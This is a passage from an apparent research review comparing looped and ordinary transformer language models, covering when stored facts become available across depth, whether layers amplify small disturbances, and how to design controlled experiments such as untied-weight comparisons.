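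A similar difference in timing appears when models recall facts. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) compares looped and ordinary models with 44 and 88 virtual layers. The looped models reached half their final score for stored facts after 23 to 65% of their depth, and the ordinary ones after 81 to 99%. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Disturbances in ordinary models

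The layers of ordinary language models mostly don't shrink small disturbances, which they should do if they acted like a loop approaching a fixed point. Noise grew slightly from layer to layer in both Qwen models that Dau and colleagues tested, but shrank in Huginn. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) followed two small ordinary models through training. Early on, the deepest layers of one became better at shrinking disturbances, but later all its layers came to amplify them.

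*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports much larger amplification for changes of about 10⁻¹⁰. Some of this probably comes from rounding. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so rounding either erases such a change or makes it about a thousand times larger. The result is important for the reproducibility of a model's output, but it is less useful for understanding how the layers treat a change of meaningful size.

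These measurements are evidence against ordinary language models contracting towards a fixed point. They don't distinguish looped models from ordinary ones, because Sona is looped and also amplifies noise. Growth in a disturbance is harder to interpret when the norm of the residual stream increases with depth. If the state and the disturbance both grow by 6% per layer, the disturbance stays the same size relative to the state.

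### Looped models as a controlled comparison

Researchers can still learn about ordinary models by comparing them with looped ones. For example, one proposed explanation for the stages of inference is that they limit the damage that great depth can do. Blayney and colleagues point out that looped models develop the same stages even though they improve with more depth, which makes this explanation less convincing. Their results also show that a model can go through the stages repeatedly without separate weights at every depth. Neither conclusion requires ordinary models to have fixed points.

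The most informative comparisons change one thing at a time. Parcae trained with one loop is a good control for Parcae trained with several, because the design is otherwise the same. Comparing Huginn with Llama is much less useful, since a difference could come from the normalization, the input injection, the training data or the loop.

Methods also carry over more easily from ordinary models to looped ones than the other way round. Unrolling a loop gives a network with ordinary layers, so the Jacobian lens and state replacement both work on it. An ordinary transformer has no loop map, so researchers can't search it for fixed points, but they can still measure how its layers amplify or shrink disturbances without assuming that the state converges.

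A more direct experiment, suggested by the untied networks in *Truncate or Not?*, would be to start a looped model and its untied version from identical weights, train both on the same data, and compare the copies of the block as they change. If the copies stayed similar, the fixed point of one copy might approximately describe the state the untied network was approaching. If they learned different functions, as the ring experiment suggests they might, the comparison could show when the fixed-point description stopped working and what replaced it.
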